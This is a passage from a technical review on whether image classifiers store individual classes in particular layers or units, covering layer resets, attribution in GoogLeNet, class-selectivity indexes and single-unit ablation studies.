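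Deleting a layer removes what it has learned, but also gives the next layer an input unlike anything it received in training. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, partly separated the two effects by keeping the layer and resetting its weights to their random values from before training, which contain no information about the images. If the network performs as well after the reset, its performance does not depend on what the layer learned. The researchers also tried fresh random values from the same distribution. They called layers "critical" if a reset seriously reduced performance and "ambient" if it did not, and changed "ambient" to "robust" in the 2022 journal version.

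In a network with three fully connected hidden layers trained on MNIST, replacing any one layer's weights with new random values reduced accuracy to chance. Resetting a layer to its initial weights did so only for the first layer. In VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, resetting early layers similarly reduced accuracy, while resetting late layers had little effect.

Veit and colleagues found that deleting any layer of VGG reduced it to chance, yet resetting its late layers to their initial weights, which erases everything they learned, apparently does little harm. The two studies used different versions of VGG, but the likely reason is that later layers need input in a familiar form, which the initial weights can still provide. Collapse after a deletion is therefore poor evidence that the layer held essential knowledge about any class.

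In residual networks, the critical layers were spread over the whole depth, often at the first block of a group. The following table excludes those first blocks. The reset column gives the mean and standard deviation over the remaining blocks, each reset on its own. For the last column, Zhang and colleagues trained networks without any of the remaining blocks, which leaves the same small network whatever the original depth.

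**Test error (%) of residual networks in Zhang and colleagues**

| Images | Layers | Intact | One block reset | Trained without the blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 8.40 | 9.77 ± 1.38 | 9.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 152 | 8.54 | 8.74 ± 0.39 | 9.23 |
| ImageNet | 50 | 34.74 | 38.54 ± 5.36 | 41.50 |
| ImageNet | 152 | 31.74 | 32.42 ± 1.55 | 41.50 |

A single block matters more when the task is harder and the network has fewer blocks. In the 50-layer ImageNet network, the large standard deviation means that removing some blocks raises the error by far more than the average of 3.8 points. The intact networks have high error rates because the researchers left out two common training aids, batch normalization and weight decay, but the differences between layers remained pronounced when these were added.

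Networks generally can't do without all of their individually dispensable layers at once. In the deeper networks, resetting all the robust layers together did serious damage, although resetting about half of them, such as every other block, could do much less. This is expected if the layers are redundant. Like Veit and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues measured only overall error.

### Recent removal studies

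Layer removal also works on newer classifiers. In *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, Viespoli and Nanni (2026) removed 8 of the 40 blocks in DINOv2, a large vision transformer, choosing those whose output was most similar to their input. The model lost less than 1% of its accuracy on ImageNet without any retraining. A loss of that size could still mean that the model no longer recognizes several classes.

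Studies of pruning, which removes individual weights instead of layers, suggest that such uneven damage is common. According to *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), Hooker and colleagues showed that pruned image classifiers can keep their overall accuracy while becoming less accurate mainly on a small set of classes and unusual images.

If removing weights harms some classes more than others, those weights did not necessarily hold the harmed classes. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) compares two ways of pruning a vision transformer, one that removes the smallest weights and one that also considers how active their inputs are. With 90% of the weights removed, both methods damaged largely the same classes (rank correlation 0.81). Those classes may have been fragile, or the two methods may have removed many of the same weights. With 70% removed, the changes in class accuracy were hard to tell from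 noise. Their standard deviation was 5.7 points, compared with 5.3 points for extra training without pruning.

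## Tracing a class score back to units in GoogLeNet

The second work that Meyes and colleagues cited, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018), estimated how much each unit contributed to a class score without removing anything from the network. It used GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and presented the results as interactive diagrams. Such estimates are approximate in most layers, but in some networks the calculation is exact at the last convolutional layer.

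### An exact case: class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, worked with networks that end in global average pooling, a step that replaces each unit's feature map with its average. (The "localization" in their title means finding an object in an image, not finding a class in a network.) Each class score is then a weighted sum of the averages:

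S(class) = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + w₃F₃ + …

F₁ is the average activity of unit 1, and w₁ is the weight that connects unit 1 to the class. Each term is one unit's contribution, and the contributions add up exactly to the score because the researchers set the bias to zero. The following network has three units and two classes, and its input is a photo of a classroom.

**Invented example 3: contributions of three units to two class scores**

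| Unit responds to | Average activity | Weight, living room | Weight, classroom | Contribution, living room | Contribution, classroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofas | 0.5 | 2 | −1 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Tables | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Blackboards | 1 | −1 | 3 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| Class score | | | | 4.0 | 8.5 |

"Classroom", the correct label, beats "living room" by 4.5 points. The table unit contributes most to the "classroom" score, but it also adds 4 points to "living room", so it accounts for only 2 points of the lead. The blackboard unit accounts for 4. "Classroom" still wins if either unit is removed alone, by 2.5 to 0 without the table unit and by 5.5 to 5 without the blackboard unit. It loses only if both are removed. Even with an exact attribution, predicting whether an ablation will change the label therefore requires calculating the scores of the competing classes too.

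The same sum can be broken down by image position instead of by unit. Multiplying each feature map by its weight for a class and adding the results gives a class activation map, which shows how much each part of the image contributed to that class's score.

The researchers looked for what they called class-specific units by ranking the units of a modified AlexNet, an early convolutional network, by their weights for each class. In a version trained on ImageNet, units that detect dog faces and body fur ranked high for "Lakeland terrier". In one trained on Places, the top units for "living room" detected sofas, tables and fireplaces, and those for "classroom" detected blackboards, chairs and tables. Tables are on both lists, and dog faces are not unique to Lakeland terriers, so a "class-specific" unit here is one that is important to a class, even if it also matters to others.

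The ranking has the advantage of applying to a whole class, since the weights are the same for every image. But it doesn't account for how active each unit usually is, and a unit with a large weight contributes little if it seldom responds. The method also requires a particular kind of network, so the researchers had to replace GoogLeNet's final layers, which raised its ImageNet error from 31.9% to 35.0%. Finally, the ranking covers only the last step before the answer. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) points out that explaining only the final part of a network is a much easier problem than explaining all of it.

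### From a photo to its units

Olah and colleagues wanted to look further back in the network. They describe a layer's activity as a cube, with two dimensions for position in the image and a third for the unit. They call a unit a channel, and a single cell of the cube, which is one unit at one position, a neuron.

One of their images is a photo of a puppy and a kitten. When GoogLeNet processes it, each position in a hidden layer produces a list of several hundred numbers, one per unit, and a number such as "unit 538: 0.7" means nothing to a reader. The researchers therefore gave every unit a picture of what it responds to, using a technique described in *Feature Visualization* (2017), an earlier article from the same group. A program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make the unit more active. The researchers replace the unit numbers with these pictures, sort them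 by activity, and call the result a semantic dictionary. At a position on the puppy's head, the strongest entries might look like a floppy ear, a dog's snout or fur. The researchers prefer pictures to words because words lose detail. For example, GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in how long and droopy the ear is and in what surrounds it.

The dictionary shows what is active, but not what effect it has. For that the researchers used a linear approximation:

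attribution of a neuron = its activity × the rate at which the class score rises with its activity

After global average pooling, the rate is the unit's weight divided by the number of positions, and the formula gives the exact contributions of class activation mapping. In earlier layers, the rate depends on the image and on the activations of all the other neurons.

Adding up the attributions of all neurons at one position shows how much that part of the photo supported a class. Adding up one unit's attributions over all positions gives the unit's total attribution, which is the relevant measure for whether units hold classes. The same formula can relate two hidden layers, for example to show which earlier units feed a floppy-ear detector. For the position attributions, the researchers also altered the calculation to suppress noise and checkerboard patterns from GoogLeNet's pooling steps,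 so these maps are not the pure approximation.

Both sums discard information. Knowing that the floppy-ear unit supported "Labrador retriever" is more useful if we also know where the ear is, but a full list of neurons would have tens of thousands of entries. As a compromise, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorization to divide the cube into a few groups. They flattened the cube into a table with a row for each position and a column for each unit, then approximated that table as a sum of a few simpler ones, each representing one group. Each simpler table is a pattern of positions multiplied by a pattern of units, with no negative numbers in either. A group might combine the fur and ear units with the area of the puppy's head.

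Code released with the article does this for the puppy and kitten, using six groups in mixed4d, a layer in the second half of the network. It numbers the groups from left to right across the photo.

**Attribution of six groups of neurons to two class scores**

| Group | Labrador retriever | Tiger cat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.51 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 3.76 | −0.31 | 4.1 |
| 3 | −1.20 | −1.98 | 0.8 |
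| 4 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.0 |
| 5 | −0.53 | 1.18 | −1.7 |
| 6 | −2.12 | 0.77 | −2.9 |

Groups 1 and 2 raise the Labrador score and slightly lower the cat score, while groups 5 and 6 do the reverse. Group 4 raises both by almost the same amount, so it doesn't help distinguish the dog from the cat. A list of the units with the highest attribution to a class can include many that raise another class's score about as much.

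The groups are specific to this photo, and Olah and colleagues write that reusing them on another image would not be effective. A group therefore can't be where the network holds the Labrador class, however high its attribution to that class.

### When the linear approximation fails

The researchers call their interfaces "speculative" and devote a section to whether people should trust them. They write that no attribution method is clearly right and that there is reason to think all current ones are somewhat wrong. They worry most that a score may depend on interactions between neurons, which a linear formula can't represent.

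Attributions can be badly wrong even with only two units. Suppose a zebra score is the sum of two units' activities, capped at 1, and both units are at 1. Raising either unit's activity doesn't change the score, so each gets an attribution of zero, as with the OR gate, even though removing both would reduce the score to zero. If the score is instead the product of the two activities, each unit gets an attribution of 1, so the attributions add up to 2 for a score of 1.

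One could instead start with both units off and credit each with the change in output when it is switched on. But the first unit switched on then gets all the credit in the OR case, and the second gets it all in the product case. The article calls this problem path-dependence and does not consider it a major concern between adjacent layers, where the relationship is nearly linear. Over longer distances, it relies on experience, reporting that attribution from high-level features to the output has been much more consistent than attribution to the input pixels.

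Later methods make the contributions sum to the class score. Melander and colleagues, whose ablations of ResNet-50 favored attribution over activity, used Integrated Gradients, which does this by averaging the rate of change over a series of steps from a baseline to the actual activity. *FaCT* (2025) describes a classifier whose scores split exactly into contributions from separate concepts. Each of these can be traced exactly to the pixels, because every step multiplies its input by weights that depend on that input.

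Neither repair lets attribution show whether the network needs a unit. In both zebra cases, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives each unit exactly half of the score, even though the network can do without either unit in the first case and needs both in the second.

### Misleading pictures

The other concern in the article is whether a unit has one consistent meaning and whether its picture conveys that meaning. Olah and colleagues chose GoogLeNet because many of its units seemed meaningful, though they did not know why it was unusual in this respect. Some units still responded to unrelated things, such as cats and cars.

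Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that feature visualizations can be entirely wrong. They added a small circuit to GoogLeNet, which they call Inception-V1, with a detector that distinguishes natural photos from the synthetic images produced by feature visualization. The circuit passes on the activity of a feather unit for photos and of a donut unit for synthetic images. The resulting unit responds to feathers in every real photo, but its visualization shows a donut. Doing this to the whole last layer lowered accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a second trick, they gave all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly the same visualization without changing the network's accuracy.

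The 2018 article used a GoogLeNet that nobody had tampered with, so the more relevant result is a check on the ordinary network. The researchers generated a picture to visualize each class's output unit, fed it back into the network, and compared the activity in every layer with the activity that real photos produce. If a picture for "cat" captures how the network recognizes cats, it should activate much the same units as photos of cats. Throughout the first two thirds of the layers, the activity from a class's picture resembled the activity from photos of that class about as little as the activity from photos of unrelated classes did. The similarity rose only in the last third.

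They also proved that knowing which inputs make a unit most and least active is not enough to predict its response to other inputs. For neural networks in general, it doesn't even guarantee a correct guess about whether the response will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. They recommend using feature visualization to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

This objection seriously weakens the names of the units but matters much less for the attributions. The check covered pictures of output units, while the article's pictures show hidden units. More importantly, the attribution formula uses only the activity and rates of change for the real photo. If the floppy-ear picture is misleading, only the label "floppy ear" is wrong, and unit 538 still contributed what the formula assigns to it. Olah and colleagues also checked their labels against real images that activated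 the units, which guards against the donut problem, though Geirhos and colleagues note that someone with access to the network can manipulate this evidence too.

### From single photos to whole classes

Showing that a unit matters to a class requires averaging its contribution over many images of that class and comparing the result with other classes. A few well-chosen photos aren't enough, because the floppy-ear unit may contribute a lot to the Labrador score for one photo and nothing for another in which the dog's ears are out of view.

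In *Linking in Style*, Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024) examined all 2,048 units in the layer before the output of a ResNet-50. They trained a linear model to convert the layer's activity into input for an image generator. They could then change one unit's activity, generate the corresponding image, and run the classifier on it. One unit, for example, controlled the size of a mushroom's cap across several kinds of fungus.

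The test of how individual units affect classification used 100 generated images from each of five dog breeds. A unit counted as relevant to a breed if changing it shifted that breed's predicted probability by more than 0.15 on average. Most breeds had relevant units of their own, and a few units were relevant to several breeds. The most widely shared unit strongly affected every breed except the border collie, whose probability hardly depended on any single unit.

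These results cover whole classes, but "relevant to one class" overstates how specific the units are. It means relevant to only one of five breeds, out of 1,000 classes, and a unit with an effect of 0.16 on pugs and 0.14 on Chihuahuas would count as unique to pugs. The method also tests units indirectly, because the generator turns a change in one unit into a new picture, perhaps of a dog with a longer snout, and that picture can alter the activity of many units. The shift in probability shows that the visible feature linked to the unit matters to the breed, but it doesn't measure how much class accuracy would drop if the unit were removed. The researchers used only generated images and deliberately chose similar breeds to bring out fine details.

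Melander and colleagues used a larger sample, calculating the contribution of every unit in a range of layers to the winning class for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. In every layer, contributions were concentrated in fewer units than activity was, and the concentration increased with depth. Early units also tended to raise the score in some parts of an image and lower it in others by similar amounts, but these two effects became less correlated in later layers.

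They then trained a second network to summarize the contributions as a set of modes, groups of units that tend to contribute together. Unlike the groups in the 2018 article, the modes are the same for all images. The training used no class labels, yet the modes tracked classes more closely than single units did. The modes were still far from exclusive to one class. Two that tracked violins in a middle layer picked out things like shiny wood and hands, both in violin images and in images of other classes. The researchers counted a mode as related to a class if the correlation was above 0.2, a low threshold when a class has only 50 of the 50,000 images. A mode that switched on for all 50 violin images and 1,200 others would have a correlation of about 0.2.

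### Features as directions

If groups of units track classes better than single units do, then single units may be the wrong place to look for classes. A feature can correspond to a direction in a layer's activity, meaning a fixed mixture of many units, each of which also takes part in other mixtures. Olah and colleagues noted that a semantic dictionary could use directions other than single units, and pointed to work on directions that keep their meaning across images.

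Researchers now usually look for such directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a list of features, under a penalty that keeps most features inactive for any one image. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) trained one on the last 512 values before the output layer of a ResNet-18 that had learned to classify Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. On average, each class strongly activated one feature of its own.

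Flovik then weakened the output layer's connections from each unit in proportion to the unit's share in the "church" feature. Accuracy on churches fell to nearly zero, with little effect on the other nine classes. This is close to what would be expected if classes were localized, except that the edit removed a direction rather than a unit. The result held across ten autoencoders with different random starts, although their features varied.

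A weaker feature responded to tower-like shapes in photos of both churches and old column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it reduced accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected churches. Flovik's explanation is that the network can also recognize churches by other features, such as steeples and stained glass. Accuracy on chain saws rose slightly, perhaps because the tower feature normally counted against that class.

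Ten dissimilar classes, examined one step before the output, are close to the easiest case for finding one feature per class. In a network trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, Flovik found more features shared between classes and more side effects from suppressing them. *Steering Sparse Autoencoder Latents to Control Dynamic Head Pruning in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports similar sharing in the final layer of a vision transformer. Each class used its own small set of features, but the overlap was about 0.38 for bowls and plates and 0.39 for beavers and squirrels, compared with almost zero for unrelated classes.

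The features also depend on the autoencoder. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) compared several designs on Imagenette photos, using activity from DINOv2, which learned without class labels. In three common designs, many features tended to be active together, while in a fourth this happened only for particular pairs. Sparsity can also discard class information. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025), a linear classifier used an autoencoder's features to recognize ImageNet classes. For the sparsest autoencoders, it did better with the feature values from before the step that sets most of them to zero. A list of one feature per class may therefore leave out weaker signals that also identify the class.

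### What the cited article supports

The 2018 article supports the claim that particular units in GoogLeNet contribute to particular class scores in individual photos. These units mostly detect parts of objects, and classes share the units. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018), in a blog post also titled *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, give the example of a floppy ear, which makes the network more likely to answer "Labrador retriever" or "beagle". A floppy-ear detector is evidence that the network has a localized representation of floppy ears, and the network would then represent Labradors as a combination of many such features.

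Meyes and colleagues needed a difference between layers, and the only one the article describes is a general progression from edges in early layers to shapes and object parts in later ones. This progression applies equally to every class, so it is an effect of the layer and not an interaction between class and layer. The article also reports no ablations or per-class accuracy figures, so it can't show that GoogLeNet depends on a given unit or layer to recognize a Labrador.

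## Indexing how selective each neuron is for a class

*Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (Rafegas, Vanrell and Alexandre, 2017), the last of the three works that Meyes and colleagues cited, scores the units of a whole network instead of examining a few photos. It proposes two indexes, one for how strongly a unit prefers a color and one for how strongly it prefers a class. The final version (Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues, 2020), published in *Pattern Recognition Letters*, has a fourth author, Guillem Arias. The researchers studied VGG-M, a classifier with five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, trained on ImageNet. They use "neuron" to mean a whole filter, or unit, as the documentation for *nefesi*, software from their group CVC-Color, shows.

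### The images that activate a unit most

For each image, the researchers took the unit's highest activation anywhere in its feature map and divided it by the highest activation the unit reached for any image. They kept the images that scored at least 70%, up to a maximum of 100, and cut out the part of each image that the unit was responding to. These crops grow with depth, from 7 by 7 pixels in conv1 through 27, 75 and 107 to 139 by 139 in conv5. A weighted average of the crops gives a picture that the paper calls the neuron feature:

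neuron feature = (w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + w_N I_N) / N

Here N is the number of crops, I₁ is the first crop, and w₁ is the activation it produces, as a fraction of the unit's maximum. The average is a recognizable picture, such as a dog's face, if the crops look alike, and a blur if they differ a lot.

The method assumes that a unit's strongest responses come from a limited set of images, an assumption that holds better in deep layers than in shallow ones. When the researchers ranked images by activation, the activations of deep units fell steeply after the first few images. Units in shallow layers responded almost as strongly to hundreds of images as to the top few, since nearly every photo contains edges.

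To check the neuron features, the researchers fed each one back into the network, and most units responded strongly to their own feature. Responses weakened from conv3 to conv5, probably because deeper units respond to more varied images, so the average doesn't closely resemble any of them. Responses were also weak in conv2, which has many texture detectors and many "dead" units that no image activates.

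### The class selectivity index

The class index uses the labels of the same crops. Each class c gets a share of the unit's activation:

f(c) = sum of w over the crops from class c / sum of w over all N crops

The index is then

γ = (N − M) / (N − 1)

where M is the smallest number of classes whose shares add up to a chosen threshold, th. If all 100 crops come from one class, M is 1 and γ is 1. If every crop comes from a different class, M is 100 and γ is 0.

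The threshold is meant to exclude classes that contribute very little. But the researchers set th to 1 in their experiments, so every class with at least one crop counts equally, whatever its weight. Suppose 60 of a unit's 100 crops show ladybugs and the other 40 each come from a different class. Then M is 41 and γ is 0.596. A second unit, with two or three crops from each of 40 classes, scores slightly higher, at 0.606, although no class dominates its crops. With th at 0.5 and equal weights, the first unit would score 1 and the second 0.84.

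The scale also depends on the number of classes. A unit whose 100 crops came at random from ImageNet's 1,000 classes would include about 95 classes and score about 0.05, so any score well above that reflects a real preference. With CIFAR-10's ten classes, M can't exceed 10, so every unit with 100 crops would score at least 0.91.

### How selectivity changes with depth

Rafegas and colleagues found no class selectivity in the shallow layers. It first became noticeable in conv3, where 5% of the 512 units were "quite class selective" and a few scored close to 1. The share rose steadily to conv5. More than half of that layer's 512 units scored above 0.6, which means their top images came from at most 40 classes, and about 20% had top images from fewer than 20 classes. Color selectivity was more common in the early layers, though around 20% of deeper units still had it.

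The researchers call 40 classes out of 1,000 very selective, which is true compared with chance but still far from one unit per class. A unit that responded equally to 40 kinds of animal would typically score about 0.64. A perfect detector of dogs in general would score only about 0.32, because ImageNet has about 120 dog breeds and 100 crops drawn evenly from them would cover about 68. The index therefore gives a lower score to a unit that detects something many classes share, even if it does so reliably. The documentation of CVC-Color's *nefesi* describes a high score as sensitivity to "a feature that belongs to a class", which is more accurate than calling the unit a detector for the class itself.

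The examples in the 2017 version include a unit for cardoons (a thistle-like plant) in conv3, one for red mushrooms in conv4, and units for ladybugs and dog faces in conv5. The 2017 version also lists a highly selective digital-clock unit in conv2, which appears to conflict with the final version's statement that shallow layers have none. A conv2 unit receives input from only 27 by 27 pixels, too small an area for a whole clock in most photos, so it probably responds to something like the glowing bars of the digits. The unit would then be a good indicator of digital clocks without representing a clock. Some units score high for both color and class, and these may mostly detect color. The researchers left the relation between classes and colors to future work.

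### An index built on averages

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted a different index from neuroscience. They averaged a unit's activity over its feature map and then over all test images of each class, and compared the class with the highest mean to the rest:

selectivity = (highest class mean − mean of the other classes) / (highest class mean + mean of the other classes)

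The result is 0 if the unit's mean activity is the same for every class and 1 if the unit is active for only one. Unlike γ, it uses every image, including those that barely activate the unit. It also uses the average of the feature map, whereas Rafegas and colleagues recorded the peak. A small ladybug in the corner of a photo can produce a high peak while hardly changing the average.

A third option is average precision, which *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* had already used in 2014 to look for "grandmother cells", neuroscientists' name for hypothetical brain cells that respond only to something as specific as one's grandmother. A grandmother cell for cats would fire strongly for all cats and nothing else. To test a unit for this, one ranks all images by the unit's response and checks how consistently the cats come first. Average precision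 is 1 if every cat ranks above every other image. The paper argues against examining only a unit's top few images, because they don't show the full range of images that activate it.

The following example has 100 classes with 1,000 images each, and each image has a single activity value, so the peak and the average of the feature map are the same.

**Invented example 4: two units scored in three ways**

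| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Activity for ladybugs | 5 for 100 close-ups, 2 for the other 900 | 3 for all 1,000 |
| Activity for the other 99 classes | 2 for every image | 4 for one image per class, 0 for the rest |
| Index of Rafegas and colleagues (th = 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Index of Morcos and colleagues | 0.07 | 0.997 |
| Average precision for ladybugs | 0.11 | 0.76 |

Unit A's top 100 images are all close-ups of ladybugs, so M is 1 and γ is (100 − 1) / (100 − 1) = 1. But its mean response is only 2.3 for ladybugs, compared with 2 for every other class, so the index based on class means is (2.3 − 2) / (2.3 + 2) = 0.07. The unit responds to nine out of ten ladybugs exactly as it responds to images of other classes. The top-image index correctly reflects that a high response identifies a ladybug with certainty, but it doesn't measure how many ladybugs the unit misses.

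Unit B shows the opposite failure. It separates ladybugs from almost everything else, but one odd image in each of the other 99 classes activates it even more. The top 100 images are therefore those 99 and a single ladybug, so M is 100 and γ is 0. The 99 images barely affect the index built on averages.

Real units are less extreme, but estimates for the same AlexNet units still vary with the measure used, and researchers have drawn different conclusions about selectivity as a result. The trend with depth is more consistent across measures. Morcos and colleagues found that their index also rose with depth in an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet.

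They point out that their index gives a low score to a unit that carries a little information about every class. They therefore repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activity reduces uncertainty about the class. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, batch normalization (a step that rescales each unit's activity during training) made units much less selective on average but increased their mutual information. A unit with a low selectivity score may therefore still help to distinguish several classes.

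### Units that respond to one class only

The strictest definition leaves no room for overlap. For Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, a unit is a local code, or localist, if its activity for every member of one class lies apart from its activity for everything else. For a unit that is active for its class, the size of the gap is

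selectivity = lowest activity for the class − highest activity for any other input

and it must be positive. Neither unit in the invented example qualifies. Unit A's lowest response to a ladybug equals its response to everything else, and unit B responds more strongly to its 99 exceptions than to any ladybug. A unit can also be "selectively off", with its activity for the class below its activity for all other inputs. The formula printed in the paper tries to cover both cases by taking the smaller of two differences, but taken literally it gives the full spread of activity for an off unit instead of the gap.

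Such a strict test is meaningful only for a fixed set of inputs, because a new input could break the pattern. Gale and colleagues therefore avoided photos and used small networks with one hidden layer, which they could test on every input. The standard task had ten classes of 50 strings, each 500 bits long. The strings in a class shared a block of 50 ones, and their other bits were partly random. The chance that a random unit would separate one class from the other 450 strings is about 4 in 10⁷¹, so any localist unit had to come from training.

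All the networks learned the task perfectly, and usually between 0% and 10% of their hidden units were localist. The number depended on several conditions:

- It fell as the researchers randomly deleted ones from the shared block, and reached zero when roughly 40% of them were gone. Localist units therefore seem to need some feature that all members of the class have in common.
- It rose under heavy dropout, a training method that randomly switches off a share of the units at each step. The average was 18 without dropout, 16 with 20% of the units switched off, 21 with 50%, 35 with 70% and 74 with 90%. The researchers suggest that several duplicate localist units protect a noisy network, since a given unit is either missing entirely or unaffected.
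- It fell drastically when the output layer had one unit per class instead of a code spread over 50 units.

Ordinary image classifiers have one output unit per class, and this arrangement suppressed localist units in the experiment. Gale and colleagues therefore expect few localist units in the layer just before the output. They also expect few in early layers, where members of a class don't yet share a simple feature, and consider the middle and upper layers more likely. This is compatible with the high scores in conv5 of VGG-M, which has fully connected layers between it and the output. But they are extrapolating from bit strings in which members of a class shared a block of bits, and photos of ladybugs have no block of pixels in common. The top-image index can't confirm that the conv5 units are localist either, because a score of 1 requires only that no other class appears among the top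 100 images, while a localist unit must also respond to every ladybug.

The evidence from larger networks concerns selectivity for visual features in general, not for classes. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied vision models with up to 5 billion parameters. They ran the same 50,000 images through two separately trained models and counted neurons as shared if, across the two models, each was the other's most correlated match. The number of shared neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, so a model with ten times as many neurons would have only three to five times as many shared ones. The shared neurons became more selective as models grew, while the rest, a growing majority, remained less selective. Untrained networks had few matches, with no trend by size. If class-selective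 units follow the same pattern, larger classifiers would have more of them, and they would be more selective, but they would make up a smaller share of the network.

### Units that respond when something is missing

Indexes based on high activity also miss what switches a unit off. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the unit's activity. They trained a tiny network to tell images with a green pixel from images without one. The output for "no green pixel" received a positive connection from a unit that detected red and blue pixels and a negative one from a unit that detected green. The images that activated this output most contained red and blue pixels but no green ones, so looking at them would suggest that the output detected red and blue rather than the absence of green.

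The same can happen in a photo classifier. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, one unit important for recognizing border collies responded to parts of border collies and was suppressed by parts of Leonbergers, another breed. Someone who labeled the unit using only the image crops that activate it most would call it a border collie unit and miss the suppression by Leonbergers.

To measure how common this is, the researchers took the 100 images that most activated each unit in the last layer before the classification step. They pasted either a random 48-by-48-pixel patch or one of the patches that activated the unit least into a random corner of each image.

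**Average activity after inserting a patch, from Hesse and colleagues**

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Units significantly suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 512 of 512 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 2,036 of 2,048 |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | 615 of 768 |

In the two convolutional networks, the suppressing patches cut activity by 65% and 81% relative to random patches. In ResNet-50, suppression was also strong in the first group of blocks but weaker in the two middle groups.

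The counts in the last column are less impressive than they look because the definition sets no minimum effect size, and almost any unit with some negative incoming weights will have patches that reduce its activity. A suppressing patch also need not correspond to a concept people would recognize. For their illustrations, the researchers started with eight patches and hand-picked three that seemed to show the same thing.

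Hesse and colleagues give a stronger demonstration, showing that a classifier can base its answer on the absence of a feature. They trained networks on photos of skin lesions in which every benign case, and no malignant one, contained a colorful patch. They then used a known technique to discourage the networks from treating the patch as a sign of a benign lesion. The networks still recognized only 17% of malignant lesions with a patch, because they had learned that malignant lesions have none. Discouraging this inference as well raised the figure to 43%.

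Both class indexes can give a low score to a unit whose activity perfectly separates one class from the rest. For example, a unit might have an activity of 0 for ladybugs and 1 for every other image. Its top 100 images would be a random sample of the other 999 classes, so γ would be about 0.05. Under the formula of Morcos and colleagues, the highest class mean would be 1 and the mean of the others would be 0.999, for a score of 0.0005. Gale and colleagues would still count the unit as localist, since it is selectively off for ladybugs.

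### What the cited paper supports

Of the three cited works, the one by Rafegas and colleagues comes closest to what Meyes and colleagues claimed, because they measured how units relate to classes throughout a network. They show that many units in the deeper layers of VGG-M respond most strongly to images from a small fraction of the classes. They only speculate that units with high selectivity scores belong to a localist code and those with low scores to a distributed one.

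The paper gives weaker support for the idea that different classes are in different layers. Selectivity rises with depth, but this is an average across classes. The cardoon unit in conv3 and the ladybug unit in conv5 hint at a difference between classes, but they are single examples, and the neuron features show dog faces, cars and flowers at several depths and sizes. A proper test would count the selective units for every class in every layer and compare the counts with the layer and class averages.

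The index's main limitation is that it measures how units respond to a class, not whether the network needs them to recognize it. The researchers did not remove any units or measure accuracy. Meyes and colleagues, who cite the paper, also mention earlier evidence that class-selective units contribute less to a robust representation than unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues found that class selectivity poorly predicts a unit's importance.

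## Whether networks need their class-selective units

A network may not need a unit that responds mostly to one class, even if the unit appears to hold that class. Morcos and colleagues tested this with a fully connected network with two hidden layers on MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet. By their account, earlier studies had described selective units or counted how many were enough for a given accuracy, but none had tested whether a unit's selectivity predicts how much the network needs it.

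### Removing units one at a time

The researchers ablated one unit at a time by clamping its activity to zero for every image, then measured how much the loss on the test images rose. The loss, which training minimizes, is for one image the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability shrinks. They then calculated the rank correlation between the units' class selectivity (the index based on class means) and the rise in loss. This is 1 if removing a more selective unit always does more damage, −1 if it always does less, and around 0 if selectivity makes no difference.

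On MNIST, the correlation between a unit's class selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units did little damage. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage than removing unselective ones. Highly selective units were also no more important than the others on ImageNet. Mutual information, the other measure, did not predict the damage any better.

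Depth explains part of the negative correlation between selectivity and damage. In all three networks, ablations in early layers did more damage than ablations in later ones, while selectivity rises with depth. These two trends would produce a negative correlation in the pooled data even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. Morcos and colleagues removed this effect by calculating the correlation separately for each layer. They found that most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and that selectivity and damage were unrelated in the later layers.

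As an indirect check, they compared each filter's selectivity with the sum of its absolute weights, which researchers who prune networks use to predict the damage from removing the filter. The two were unrelated on ImageNet and negatively correlated on CIFAR-10. Weight size may be a poor predictor, however, which would weaken this check. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, ranked individual weights by size and by the accuracy lost when each was set to zero. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by about 25% at most, compared with the 10% expected by chance. They tested only single weights, though, and a filter's total could still be a better predictor.

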